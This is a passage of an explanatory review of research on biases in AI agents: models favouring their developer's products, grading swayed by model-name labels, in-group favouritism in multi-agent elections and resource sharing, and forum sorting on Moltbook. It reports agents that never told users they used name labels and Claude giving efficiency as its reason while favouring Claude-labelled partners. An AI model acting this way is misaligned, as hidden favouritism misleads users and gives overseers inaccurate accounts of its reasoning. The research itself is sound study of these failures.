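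Betley and colleagues describe the bias towards Anthropic as small. They developed most of their tasks by testing them on Claude models first, which may make Claude look worse than its competitors. They suggest the bias may come from the documents that set out how each company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's document discusses the company's mission and Claude's part in its commercial success, although it says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. OpenAI's document rules out treating the company's revenue as a goal in its own right.

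Pinkowish's *LLMs Play Favorites* (2026) tested procurement, which is closer to the hinge buyer's job. Four models each acted as a procurement assistant and chose between AI vendors: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The four proposals differed only in the vendor's name, and their order rotated over more than 5,000 runs. In some runs, the prompt named one of the vendors as the assistant's creator, usually falsely. Telling a model who made it changed which vendor it recommended, so a sentence that any product built on a model might include in its prompt can change a purchasing decision. But OpenAI's two models also favoured OpenAI when the prompt said nothing about their creator, which suggests that training plays a part.

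Developer bias doesn't look like a fixed trait of a model family. GPT models favoured their developer as procurement assistants but not as investment advisers. Claude favoured Anthropic as an investment adviser, but built on OpenAI's tools when run without its wrapper. However, *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* found the bias in models from all three large American developers, most strongly in OpenAI's. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 places higher than benchmark results would justify, equivalent to moving up one place in one of every five rankings.

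Some models favour a competitor. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a reviewer built on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, rated work differently depending on which model name was attached to it. In English, it ranked its own family last of 12 and ranked every Anthropic name above every Alibaba name. OpenAI's gpt-oss, by contrast, favoured its own family.

The website Amplifying asked three coding agents the same 60 questions about developer tools in English and in Chinese. The agents were Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each running in its own developer's wrapper. Kimi K3 didn't always choose its own developer. In one run, a user asked in English which company's model to build into an app, and it recommended Anthropic's. Asked in Chinese, it recommended DeepSeek's or Moonshot's, because developers in China can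 reach and pay for them directly. According to Amplifying, Chinese vendors' share of all picks rose from 1% in English to 23.9% in Chinese for Claude, and from 2.7% to 49.3% for GLM-5.2. Because both agents shifted in the same direction, agents like these might sort by their users' country more than by lineage.

### Names on the work

A model's name can sway an agent that has been asked to choose on quality. Betley and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex a file of questions, each with four answers, and asked them to pick the best answer to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the researchers randomly labelled them as the work of Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. An unbiased grader would therefore have picked each label 25% of the time.

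Claude Code and Codex both preferred answers labelled with the name of a more capable model, whichever company had made it. They also favoured their own developer, but less strongly. In mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the Claude Opus 3 label 37% of the time and the GPT-4o label 26%. Codex favoured GPT-4o on general questions but treated the two labels alike on proofs. In 500 sessions per agent, neither told the user that it had used the labels.

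This can be consistent with the fair marking of code in *The Quiet Bundling* because the tasks differ. When code is marked one piece at a time and some pieces are much better than others, a label is unlikely to change the mark much. Four answers from the same model will often be about equally good, so a name can break the tie. The hinge buyer's situation may be closer to choosing among those answers, since two reputable rating services would also be hard to tell apart on merit.

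If every agent trusts the name of the strongest model, agents of all lineages will defer to that model. A preference for their own lineage's label would instead divide agents by lineage, but in this experiment it was the weaker of the two effects.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

Most tools an agent might use have nothing to do with its developer. For weather forecasts or translation, there may be five interchangeable services from companies that don't make language models. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, each group with 100 requests that any service in it could handle. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once.

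Their measure of bias compares a model's choices with an even split. If there are *K* services and service *i* receives a share *P*ᵢ of the calls, then

bias = ½ × the sum over all services of |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

The bias equals the fraction of calls that would have to move to other services to make the split even. With five services, it is 0 if each receives 20% of the calls and 0.8 if one receives them all. If one service gets 60% and the other four get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. The seven models tested scored from 0.25 (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 0.37 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The same formula, applied to positions in the list instead of services, gave scores from 0.17 to 0.50, so list order also affected the models' choices considerably.

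Two models could both get a high score of 0.8 by sending every call to the same service or by each sending every call to a different one, so Blankenstein and colleagues also correlated the models' choices. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen model tended to favour and avoid the same services, although they came from five developers. Only GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, a smaller model specialised in using tools, did not share this pattern. For ordinary tools, then, the danger is that agents from different developers all rely on the same few suppliers.

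The best predictor of a service's popularity was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, though all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Training also affects which services a model chooses. When the researchers further trained a small Qwen model on about 3.5 million tokens (words and parts of words) full of material about one rarely chosen service, that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A developer that trained its models heavily on documentation for its own products might unintentionally lead them to favor those products in the same way.

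One proposed remedy uses a small model to filter out tools that can't do the job, and the program then picks one of the remaining tools at random. Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable, and it kept 89% of all the suitable tools. Picking at random spread GPT-4.1 mini's choices far more evenly across tools.

This would help with both dangers, since a random draw doesn't depend on the agent's lineage or on what other agents prefer. But if the tools only look equivalent, a random draw will send some calls to a worse one. A random draw between hinge makers would make sense only after someone had checked that each could make the hinges. The filter could also become a monoculture. If every agent used the same small model to draw up its shortlist, a supplier that the model wrongly rejected would be missing from every shortlist.

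### How small details steer agents

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) studied what makes a model pick one tool over another. Tools offered through the Model Context Protocol often require different input fields even when they do the same thing. Among 169 records of tools called "send_email", they counted 78 different sets of fields. They then changed one detail at a time and had five models, each from a different developer, choose between the versions.

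Input fields had the largest and most consistent effect. In choices between two tools, renaming the field "to" as "recipient_id" cut a tool's share to between 1% and 10%, while "receiver" left it at 35% to 51%. This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests an internal identification number, which the user's request didn't include. In the three-tool comparisons, among changes that had a clear effect, changing the fields typically multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 46, while changing the server's name multiplied them by about 4.

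The models mostly leaned the same way. Of 23 statistically clear effects of input fields on their choices, 22 favoured the more common form. This again implies that agents would crowd onto the same tools rather than split by lineage, and it could benefit suppliers that follow convention. The models also responded to differences in what the tools could do. When a request included someone to copy in and only one tool could do that, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

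The models often picked whichever tool came first when the tools differed in little but name. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models picked the first one 92% to 100% of the time. Whoever arranges such a list is in effect choosing for the agents, whichever developer's model they run on.

### When the same page divides the buyers

A product's position on the page can also lead models from different lineages to choose differently. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it.

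All three models preferred the top row, but they favored different positions within it. The published coefficients imply the following chances of a model buying the product in each top-row position when all eight products are identical. If a model chose evenly, each position would have a 12.5% chance.

| Place in the top row | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 37% | 13% |
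| Second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |

If a shop showed everyone the same page, GPT buyers would gather at one seller and Claude buyers at another, even though no agent had any view about lineage. The models also differed in which products they chose. Claude bought a Fitbit Inspire in 45% of runs with fitness watches, while the other two bought it in about 25%. In some categories the models made similar choices. For example, none of them ever bought the Amazon Basics or the Arrow stapler.

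Sellers could widen these gaps on purpose. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, those products gained an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share, depending on the buyer's model. A seller that tuned its descriptions to one lineage might end up selling mainly to agents from that lineage.

Groups that form around such quirks may not last. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares changed substantially and the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top row. The preferences of Claude Code and Codex seem more durable, since *The Quiet Bundling* reports the same results with newer models.

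In the simulated Magentic Marketplace, the order of search results had little effect on the best models' choices. But Bansal and colleagues found that every model accepted the first proposal it received in 60% to 100% of cases, which gave the first business to respond a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. This does no harm when the offers are equal, but an agent that habitually takes the first offer will miss a better one that arrives a moment later.

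A longer list of search results didn't make up for this. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses listed, and customers generally did worse when their agents had more results to consider. Hinge buyers of every lineage would therefore tend to buy from the fastest suppliers. Speed could divide them by lineage only if agents from the same developer answered one another faster, for example because they ran on the same servers. The simulation didn't test this. Its agents also couldn't learn from past purchases, so a real buyer that kept records might become more patient.

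### Model, wrapper, label and default

Claude's preference for Anthropic's tools came fairly clearly from the coding wrapper, which added almost 60 percentage points or more to Anthropic's share. Without it, the model leaned towards OpenAI. Labels had a much smaller effect on grading, with a gap of 11 points between the two leading names when Claude Code chose between proofs. Training seems to matter most in advice, where Claude favoured Anthropic even without a coding wrapper. These figures come from different tasks, so they can't meaningfully be added together.

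Defaults are harder to measure. A default is what happens when nobody specifies otherwise, such as taking the first tool in a list or the first offer to arrive. One hint that defaults matter is that Codex almost always chose its own model as judge when it had to think of candidates itself, but did so less often when the prompt listed alternatives.

| Source of the preference | Likely effect on a mixed population | Remedy |
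|---|---|---|
| Model | Slants some advice towards the developer, but draws most lineages to the same ordinary tools | Retraining by the developer, or random choice among suitable tools |
| Wrapper | Divides agents by lineage if each developer's wrapper favours its own products | Removing the cue, or running the model in a neutral wrapper |
| Label | Draws agents to the most prestigious name, with a weaker pull towards the home developer | Hiding the names until the agent has decided |
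| Default | Depends on who sets the default and whether every agent gets the same one | Listing alternatives, shuffling the list, waiting for several offers |

Removing misleading information tends to work better than telling an agent to ignore it. Telling shopping agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect. In the grading experiment, Betley and colleagues told the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment, which eliminated Claude Code's bias but not Codex's. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, which hid the names, eliminated the bias in both.

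Hiding names wouldn't help when the agent is choosing between the products themselves, as with a kit or a judge, so the buyer has to decide in advance. If the furniture maker wants a model from another lineage to review its orders, its instructions should require that model by name, since Claude Code usually overrode a recommendation.

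## Do agents favour partners of their own kind?

An agent may favour its own kind by choosing similar partners, treating them better, or adopting their views more readily. Only the choice of partners sorts a population directly, but poor treatment could drive dissimilar agents away. Distrust of outsiders would also weaken a cross-lineage check, even if no agent ever changed partners. For example, if the furniture maker insists on a reviewer from another lineage, the purchasing agent can't choose who checks its orders, but it can still withhold information from that reviewer or ignore its objections.

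In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, agents with human attributes chose their own connections. The experiment used GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models, and the networks divided most by religion and political orientation. Models learn from human writing, so the agents may have been reproducing how people pick their friends. The result is therefore little evidence about whether agents favour partners from their own model family.

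### Elections among labelled agents

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested model families directly in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The families were Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. Half the configurations had the same number of agents from each family, and the other half had unequal numbers.

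The groups played two games. In Leader Election, at least three quarters of the agents must vote for the same candidate within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents vote one another out, and removing an agent takes about two thirds of the votes. The group wins once the number of survivors is no larger than the smallest family was at the start. In both games, the agents in a group win or lose together, and no agent gains anything if a member of its own family is elected or survives. Each round, every agent casts a vote and sends it, with a short message, to two agents of its choice.

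The researchers varied only what the prompts told agents about one another:

- In unlabelled groups, agents knew one another only by number.
- In labelled groups, each agent saw its own model family and everyone else's.
- In mislabelled groups, every agent carried the name of a family it didn't belong to, and believed or disbelieved it as it liked.
- In colour groups, words such as "teal" and "coral" replaced the family names. The colours either matched the real families or cut across them.

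To find out whether a group had split, Del Giudice and colleagues built an agreement graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it had written to. The weight of the arrow from A to B is

*w*(A→B) = (times B's next vote matched the vote A had sent) / (times A wrote to B)

If A writes to B in five rounds and B's next vote matches A's in four of them, the weight is 0.8. A match doesn't prove that A persuaded B, since B may have already decided how to vote.

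The first measure divides the average weight between agents with the same label by the average weight between agents with different labels. A ratio of 1 means the labels make no difference. Pairs that never wrote to each other count as zero, so the ratio rises when agents write more often to agents with their own label or vote with them more often. It therefore doesn't distinguish between choosing a partner and adopting its view.

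For the second measure, an algorithm searches the graph, without using the labels, for communities, which are sets of agents that agree more with one another than with the rest. Adjusted mutual information then measures how well these communities match the labels. The score is about 0 when they match no better than chance and 1 when they match exactly. The researchers counted a configuration as split only if both measures were clearly above chance over 50 runs.

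All 24 configurations with true or shuffled family names split, and none of the 12 unlabelled ones did. These are the results for groups of 12 with equal families:

| What the agents saw | Leader Election: ratio | Leader Election: match | Exclusion: ratio | Exclusion: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 1.16 | 0.06 | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| True family names | 1.74 | 0.31 | 2.98 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled names, scored by the name shown | 1.45 | 0.23 | 2.49 | 0.58 |
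| Shuffled names, scored by the actual model | 1.10 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 0.03 |

The last two rows come from the same runs. If sharing a model had drawn agents together, the bottom row would show it, but its figures are close to those for groups without labels. The agents split by displayed name instead. In two of the mislabelled configurations the communities also matched the true families, but this is a result of the family sizes. With families of four, three and two, giving every agent a false name always leaves one whole family sharing the same false name.

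The names didn't need to mean anything either, as agents labelled with colours split in every configuration. In Exclusion, colours that cut across the model families produced matches of 0.72 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.69 for shuffled family names. The reputation of Gemma or Qwen therefore can't be the main cause of the splits.

Agents were poor at noticing that a label was false. When asked which family they belonged to, models with no label in the prompt answered correctly 35% of the time. Models given a false label repeated it 78% of the time and named their true family 11% of the time. Del Giudice and colleagues also tested whether models respond to their own family's writing style. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, whatever the labels, but the probability it gave to matching another agent's vote depended on the label.

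### What the labels cost

Labelled groups took longer to decide and failed more often. The table compares unlabelled groups with truthfully labelled ones. The token counts cover both messages and reasoning.

| Task and group size | Success | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
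| Leader Election, 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

Across the two games, labels increased the number of rounds by an average of 30% and tokens by 55%, and the success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which only eight of 100 unlabelled groups and no labelled groups finished.

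GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with known answers. In this test, the agents discussed a question and elected a leader, whose answer counted as the group's. These groups also split by label, with matches of 0.28 to 0.40 for true names. This test comes closest in the study to measuring shared error, but the agreement graph recorded votes for a leader, so it doesn't show that agents adopted wrong answers from others with their label. A group also failed if it elected nobody in time, so slower elections may explain part of the drop in success.

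It is unclear how far these games resemble a market. In Leader Election, agents without labels can barely tell one another apart, and a label gives them something to organise around. In Exclusion, the target number of survivors equals the size of the smallest family, so keeping one family and removing the rest is an obvious plan. When the labels were true, between 32% and 62% of messages named a model family. In one mislabelled run, a Qwen agent whose prompt called it Gemma described "a race between the Qwen-led coalition and a unified GPT front" and urged others to join the GPT side. GPT was neither its real family nor its announced one, so this looks more like coalition politics than loyalty.

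Two findings suggest that labels could affect a purchasing agent's choice of hinge supplier, even though suppliers differ in price, delivery time and record, which are better grounds for choosing than a name. First, the groups split on the science questions even though agents had a good reason to prefer one leader over another. Second, labelled groups decided no faster than unlabelled ones, though they should have if labels merely helped agents coordinate.

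### How agents treat a partner they did not choose

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, did not let agents choose their partners. Each simulation split 20 agents, all running on the same model, evenly into two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the program picked one agent and a random partner. The agent could compliment, cooperate with, criticise or gossip to its partner, offer it an alliance, or stay neutral. Lee ran 360 simulations, 20 for each combination of six model families and three conditions.

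All six models favoured partners from their own group when the prompts showed the partner's group, but treated both groups alike when the prompts hid it. One Qwen agent trusted two partners equally, at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it greeted the one from the other group politely and, on the next turn, complimented the one from its own. Across all its turns, Qwen complimented its own group 15 percentage points more often than the other group and cooperated with it 16 points more often. It stayed neutral towards the other group 30 points more often than towards its own.

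No model criticised or gossiped more when the labels appeared, so an auditor who counted each type of action would miss the bias. Detecting it requires a record of who received each action.

By the end of the simulation, agents trusted their own group more than the other by between 0.014 and 0.100, depending on the model. These figures depend partly on the simulation's rules, because a compliment automatically raises both agents' trust by 0.15. Lee estimates that, under those rules, each percentage point of difference in treatment widens the final trust gap by about 0.012. In a market with other rules, the same small differences in treatment would produce a larger or smaller gap.

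The evidence that this bias produces clusters is weaker. Lee linked pairs of agents that trusted each other and measured how much more common links were within groups than between them. The difference was clear in only two models, Qwen and Falcon. The other four leaned the same way, but not clearly. Lee also limited how often agents could cooperate, expecting this to increase the bias, but average bias didn't increase in any model.

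Lee's models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested much stronger ones: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked whether a model acts as though another model's welfare matters, without assuming that models have welfare. In one of their seven settings, a model manages a subagent that has received abusive comments on its code. In another, a model fills a shared computing queue while a second agent waits for a turn, and can give up some of its own jobs.

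Claude and Gemini treated partners from their own family better, while Grok treated Grok worse than it treated other models. Claude showed consideration towards Claude models 48% of the time and towards the others 36%. Claude's gap appeared in five of the seven settings, but it didn't replicate in one of those five. Gemini's bias came mainly from the two settings where Claude's was close to zero.

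Averaged over all five models, Gemini received the best treatment and Grok the worst. How well Gemini treated Gemini and how badly Grok treated Grok could therefore partly reflect a ranking that other models share, rather than similarity.

The evidence for Claude is firmer because Cassel and colleagues varied the partner's label separately from its actual model. In a simulated procurement task where Claude could give resources to another agent, it did so 51% of the time when the partner was GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus, and 15% of the time when the partner was Claude Opus labelled as GPT-5.5. Across all the combinations, the label had a clear effect and the actual model had no detectable effect. This matches the result of the mislabelled elections, this time in a leading commercial model.

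Claude seldom acknowledged the bias. It once reasoned "We're both the same model doing legitimate independent work" when deciding to share the computing queue, but it admitted to being influenced by identity in only 10% of the transcripts with a Claude partner. In the procurement task, it usually said that it gave to Claude because this was efficient, and that it refused others because it was focusing on its own task. It rated both models' ability at about 75 out of 100, so expected competence doesn't explain the gap.

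The job description also affected how much Claude gave. When agents shared capacity for testing software, Claude gave at close to the maximum rate if its prompt made it responsible for every agent's results, and very little if it was instructed to look after its own service. Identity made the most difference when the prompt contained little about the role. A furniture maker could therefore make favouritism less likely by stating plainly what its agent owes a reviewer.

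### Whose wrong answer an agent adopts

A cross-lineage check depends on the purchasing agent believing the reviewer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models would believe other participants, using nine sets of questions. They showed each model a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants, and counted how often the model abandoned its own judgement for that answer.

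The models gave in to the others 13.3% of the time when the prompt had no labels, 16.4% when it said the others belonged to the model's own family, and 6.9% when it said they belonged to another family. Ten of the 12 models followed their own family more, but only the drop for other families was statistically significant.

The other family in these tests was always GPT, so the drop could reflect a low opinion of GPT. But an arbitrary label was enough to produce a drop, as in the elections. When Soffer and colleagues divided participants into a "blue" and a "green" group with no explanation, the models followed members of the other group even less often, 4.2% of the time.

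Distrusting outsiders helped here because they were always wrong. Another test was closer to the furniture maker's case, with one participant giving the right answer. When that participant was an outsider, the model was more likely to follow its own group's wrong answer, doing so 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when nobody disagreed. These figures are averages across family, colour and human-or-AI labels.

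Most of this bias disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. They then followed unlabelled participants 6.7% of the time, their own group 8.1% and the other group 5.6%, and the differences were no longer significant. The outsider's correct answer no longer backfired. A slight bias remained for the colour groups. An agent that reasons before it approves an order should be less prone to this bias, though an operator may choose a cheaper model that answers immediately.

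Reasoning didn't prevent the splits in the elections, where the agents wrote long private deliberations before voting. The difference may be due to the task. A model can work out the answer to a science question and check the majority's answer against it, but thinking harder doesn't reveal which of 12 nearly identical agents should lead. An agent can check whether a certificate covers a particular factory if it has the documents.

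### When agents pick their opposites

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) let agents choose a partner for a job and found the opposite of homophily. A "host" agent received a task, such as planning a company's entry into Japan, and descriptions of six candidates. According to the prompt, all six had the same model, abilities, tools and cost, and differed only in personality. Five were each high on a different "Big Five" personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism), and the sixth was average on all of them.

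Hosts without a personality chose partners according to the task. In 150 trials, they picked the conscientious candidate 68.7% of the time, the open one 22.0% and the neurotic one 9.3%. They picked the open candidate for every creative task and the neurotic one to look for flaws. No host picked the extraverted, agreeable or average candidates.

Wang and colleagues then gave the hosts personalities and ran another 225 trials. Hosts chose a candidate of their own type in 25 trials, or 11.1%, compared with the 16.7% expected if they had picked at random from the six candidates. Random picking is a low baseline, however, because some types suited the tasks much better than others. The five host types appeared equally often, so if they had all chosen as the neutral hosts did, they would have picked their own type in (68.7% + 22.0% + 9.3% + 0% + 0%) / 5 = 20% of trials, or 45 times.

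Most of the shortfall of 20 came from the conscientious hosts. If they had chosen as neutral hosts did, they would have picked a conscientious partner about 31 times in 45, but they did so 13 times. They usually explained that they could carry out a plan themselves and needed someone who had ideas or could spot risks. Open hosts chose their own type about as often as neutral hosts chose it. The result is strong evidence against a general attraction to similar personalities, and somewhat narrower evidence that agents seek out their opposites.

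Every host and candidate in this study ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The experiment varied one part of an agent's policy but not its underlying model, so it can't show whether Claude would pick a GPT partner to cover its own weaknesses. The hosts also saw only written descriptions of the candidates, and a host that had worked with an agreeable partner might have valued it more.

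Even so, this is the clearest test of how agents choose partners for a purpose. The agents that linked by hobby or favourite colour in the network experiment described earlier had no shared task, and neither did those in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's study. Agents may choose partners similar to themselves when nothing else distinguishes the candidates, but choose those suited to the work when they have a task. If so, the hinge buyer is most likely to favour its own kind when two reviewers look equally good.

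### Similarity scores and real names

Agents can also respond to similarity out of self-interest, as in the theory of the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested whether they do. Nine models played single-round games against a partner, after a prompt stated how similar the two were on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model made ten decisions at every similarity score.

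Six models behaved roughly as the theory predicts. They always cheated at 0% similarity, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated above a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini cheated at every score, typically because it treated the partner's decision as something it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven cases out of ten, and then fell back to zero as the score approached 100%. GPT-4o chose almost at random, cooperating slightly more often as the score rose.

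This is mixed evidence for favouritism. A purchasing agent built on one of the six models might deal more honestly with a copy of itself than with a stranger, while one built on Claude Haiku might cheat a copy. The models reasoned mostly about their own gain and seldom about the joint good, so even the cooperative ones were not being generous to their own kind. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise.

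When models read a partner's reasoning and judged how similar the partner was to themselves, they consistently rated it as highly similar. This would work against sorting, because an agent that sees every partner as similar to itself has little reason to favour its own kind.

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) found that revealing real model names made agents behave more alike. Seven models, including ones from the Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and Kimi families, planned a food-delivery app in a group chat. Two other models classified every message by behaviours such as taking the lead, agreeing with someone or making a technical proposal. El Kandoussi then scored how similarly the agents behaved, with 1 meaning that two agents showed these behaviours in the same proportions.

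The average score was 0.56 when agents had neutral names such as "Agent-A" and 0.77 when they had their real names, not far below the 0.85 of a group that ran entirely on one Llama model. Under their real names, all the agents talked more about technical design, and led and agreed less.

This result does not necessarily contradict the elections, where names drove agents apart, because the two studies measured different things. El Kandoussi recorded how agents talked in a chat that everyone could read, and no agent chose a partner. Members of two hostile factions can still talk in the same way. The names in the chat also gave agents less basis for forming factions, since most identified a single agent, whereas in the elections several agents always shared each label. The chat result suggests a different risk for a mixed population. If agents of different lineages see one another's names, they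 may lose some of the variety that made the mix useful.

### What each experiment measured

| Study | Behaviour measured | What made partners alike | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Giudice and colleagues | Choosing contacts and voting with them, combined | Displayed family or colour | Favoured own label | Five open-weight families, plus a sixth in a check |
| Lee | Treating an assigned partner | Invented group name | Favoured own group | Six small open-weight models |
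| Cassel and colleagues | Treating an assigned partner | Displayed family | Claude and Gemini favoured their own, Grok did the reverse | One leading model each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Kimi families |
| Soffer and colleagues | Adopting a wrong answer | Family, colour, human or AI | Followed outsiders less, except humans | 12 open-weight models |
| Wang and colleagues | Choosing a partner | Personality | Chose own type less than chance | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
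| *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* | Treating an assigned partner | Stated similarity score | Six of nine cooperated more with similar partners | Nine models, commercial and open-weight |
| El Kandoussi | Style of conversation | Nothing (real names shown or hidden) | Names made agents more alike | Seven open-weight models |

None of these experiments gave a leading commercial model a list of partners with equal records and different lineages and let it pick one, which is the choice that matters most for sorting by lineage. Cassel and colleagues used leading models but assigned each a single partner, and Wang and colleagues offered a free choice but held the lineage fixed. The elections let models choose between candidates of different lineages, but used only open-weight models of modest size. None of these studies included Claude Fable 5, although it slanted its career advice towards Anthropic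 in the experiments on developer bias.

### Hiding the labels

Del Giudice and colleagues and Lee both tried to prevent favouritism by not telling agents who belonged to which group, and both succeeded. Unlabelled groups showed no significant split in any configuration, and the bias between Kappa and Tilon stayed close to zero for all 500 turns.

If lineage were hidden from everyone, it would be hard to arrange for an agent of one lineage to check the work of another, so Del Giudice and colleagues propose hiding it only from the agents. The software that coordinates the agents would keep a record of each one's provider, and the agents would see one another's relevant skills. The furniture maker's system could then pick a reviewer from another lineage and introduce it to the purchasing agent as "reviewer 2".

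The harder problem is that almost any shared tag can serve as a label. If colours are enough to split a group, company names probably are too, and an Agent2Agent card shows the provider's name even though the protocol hides the model. When Lee's experiment cut the labels to two mentions per turn, one for each agent's group, between 34% and 80% of the bias remained. Removing only some of the labels may therefore bring only part of the benefit.

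In an open ecosystem, there is also nobody controlling what every agent sees. An agent can falsely introduce itself as Claude, and this could help it, since GPT-5.5 did much better under a Claude label in the procurement test. Verifying identities would stop such impersonation but not the favouritism, because groups with true labels split at least as readily as most groups with false ones.

Labels meant to indicate quality don't solve the problem either. When Soffer and colleagues described some participants as "safety-aligned" and others as not, the models followed the safety-aligned participants' wrong answers 19.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% without any label. The models also still favoured participants with the same status as their own.

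The experiments also don't show how long anonymity lasts. The elections ran for at most 30 rounds, and no agent in an unlabelled group mentioned a model family. Two purchasing agents that deal with each other every day for a year would have far more text from which to identify each other's model family, and each model already predicts its own family's text slightly better.

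## What agent social platforms show

The experiments on favouritism studied small groups of agents under rules set by a researcher. Data from two social networks for AI agents cover much larger populations over several months. One is Moltbook, the forum site described earlier. The other is Chirper.ai, where accounts post, reply and follow one another as on X. On both, agents ended up near others that wrote like them, but it is much harder to establish why.

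### Moltbook's forums grow apart

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses an archive of Moltbook's first 100 days, up to 6 May 2026. The archive contains 3.1 million posts and 1.7 million comments by about 179,000 agents in 8,683 forums. Most forums were too quiet to study, so the researchers kept 42 that each had at least 50 agents, 500 posts and eight active weeks. They excluded the catch-all "general" forum, which had 155,566 agents. The final sample contained 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents.

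A small language model turned each post into a list of 384 numbers, so that posts with similar meanings got similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the posts have little in common. For each forum and week, Li and colleagues averaged this similarity over pairs of posts, then fitted a trend line.

Of 42 forums, 12 had posts that became clearly more alike, 8 had posts that became clearly less alike, and 22 showed no clear trend. The forums that converged were mostly small and specialised, such as "agentinfrastructure" with 97 agents. Those that diverged included the largest forum, "introductions". Random samples from across the forums became slightly less alike over time, so the 12 converging forums went against the general trend.

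The forums' vocabularies also moved apart. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two forums is 0 if they use each word at the same rate, and it grows as their word choices differ. The average divergence rose from 0.39 to 0.52 over 18 weeks. It increased for 816 of the 861 pairs of forums, though the increase was clear for only 443. Falling activity could explain part of the rise, because two small samples of the same vocabulary overlap less than two large ones. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that posting across Moltbook fell by 48% when the platform changed its instructions to agents around 1 March.

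### Joining, staying and changing

A forum's posts can become more alike because similar agents join, because agents that don't fit leave, or because members change how they write. Joining and leaving are forms of sorting, while a change in members' writing could be influence. Li and colleagues tested for all three.

| Process | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | A newcomer's first post against its chosen forum and against a random other forum | Similarity of 0.47 with the chosen forum and 0.34 with the other |
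| Staying | Agents whose posts were more typical of their forum against those whose posts were less typical | Active for 3.69 weeks on average, against 3.40 |
| Changing | The trend among agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks | No clear convergence in any forum that converged overall |

The researchers conclude that agents arrive already suited to a forum and that those that fit stay longer. The result for long-standing members is the most informative, because if agents gradually picked up a forum's style, those that had been there longest should show it most.

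This may not apply to agents that remember more. According to Li and colleagues, Moltbook agents don't appear to have an explicit memory of their own past, and write each post from their standing instructions and the current thread. A purchasing agent that saves a forum's advice to memory could change in ways that Moltbook agents can't.

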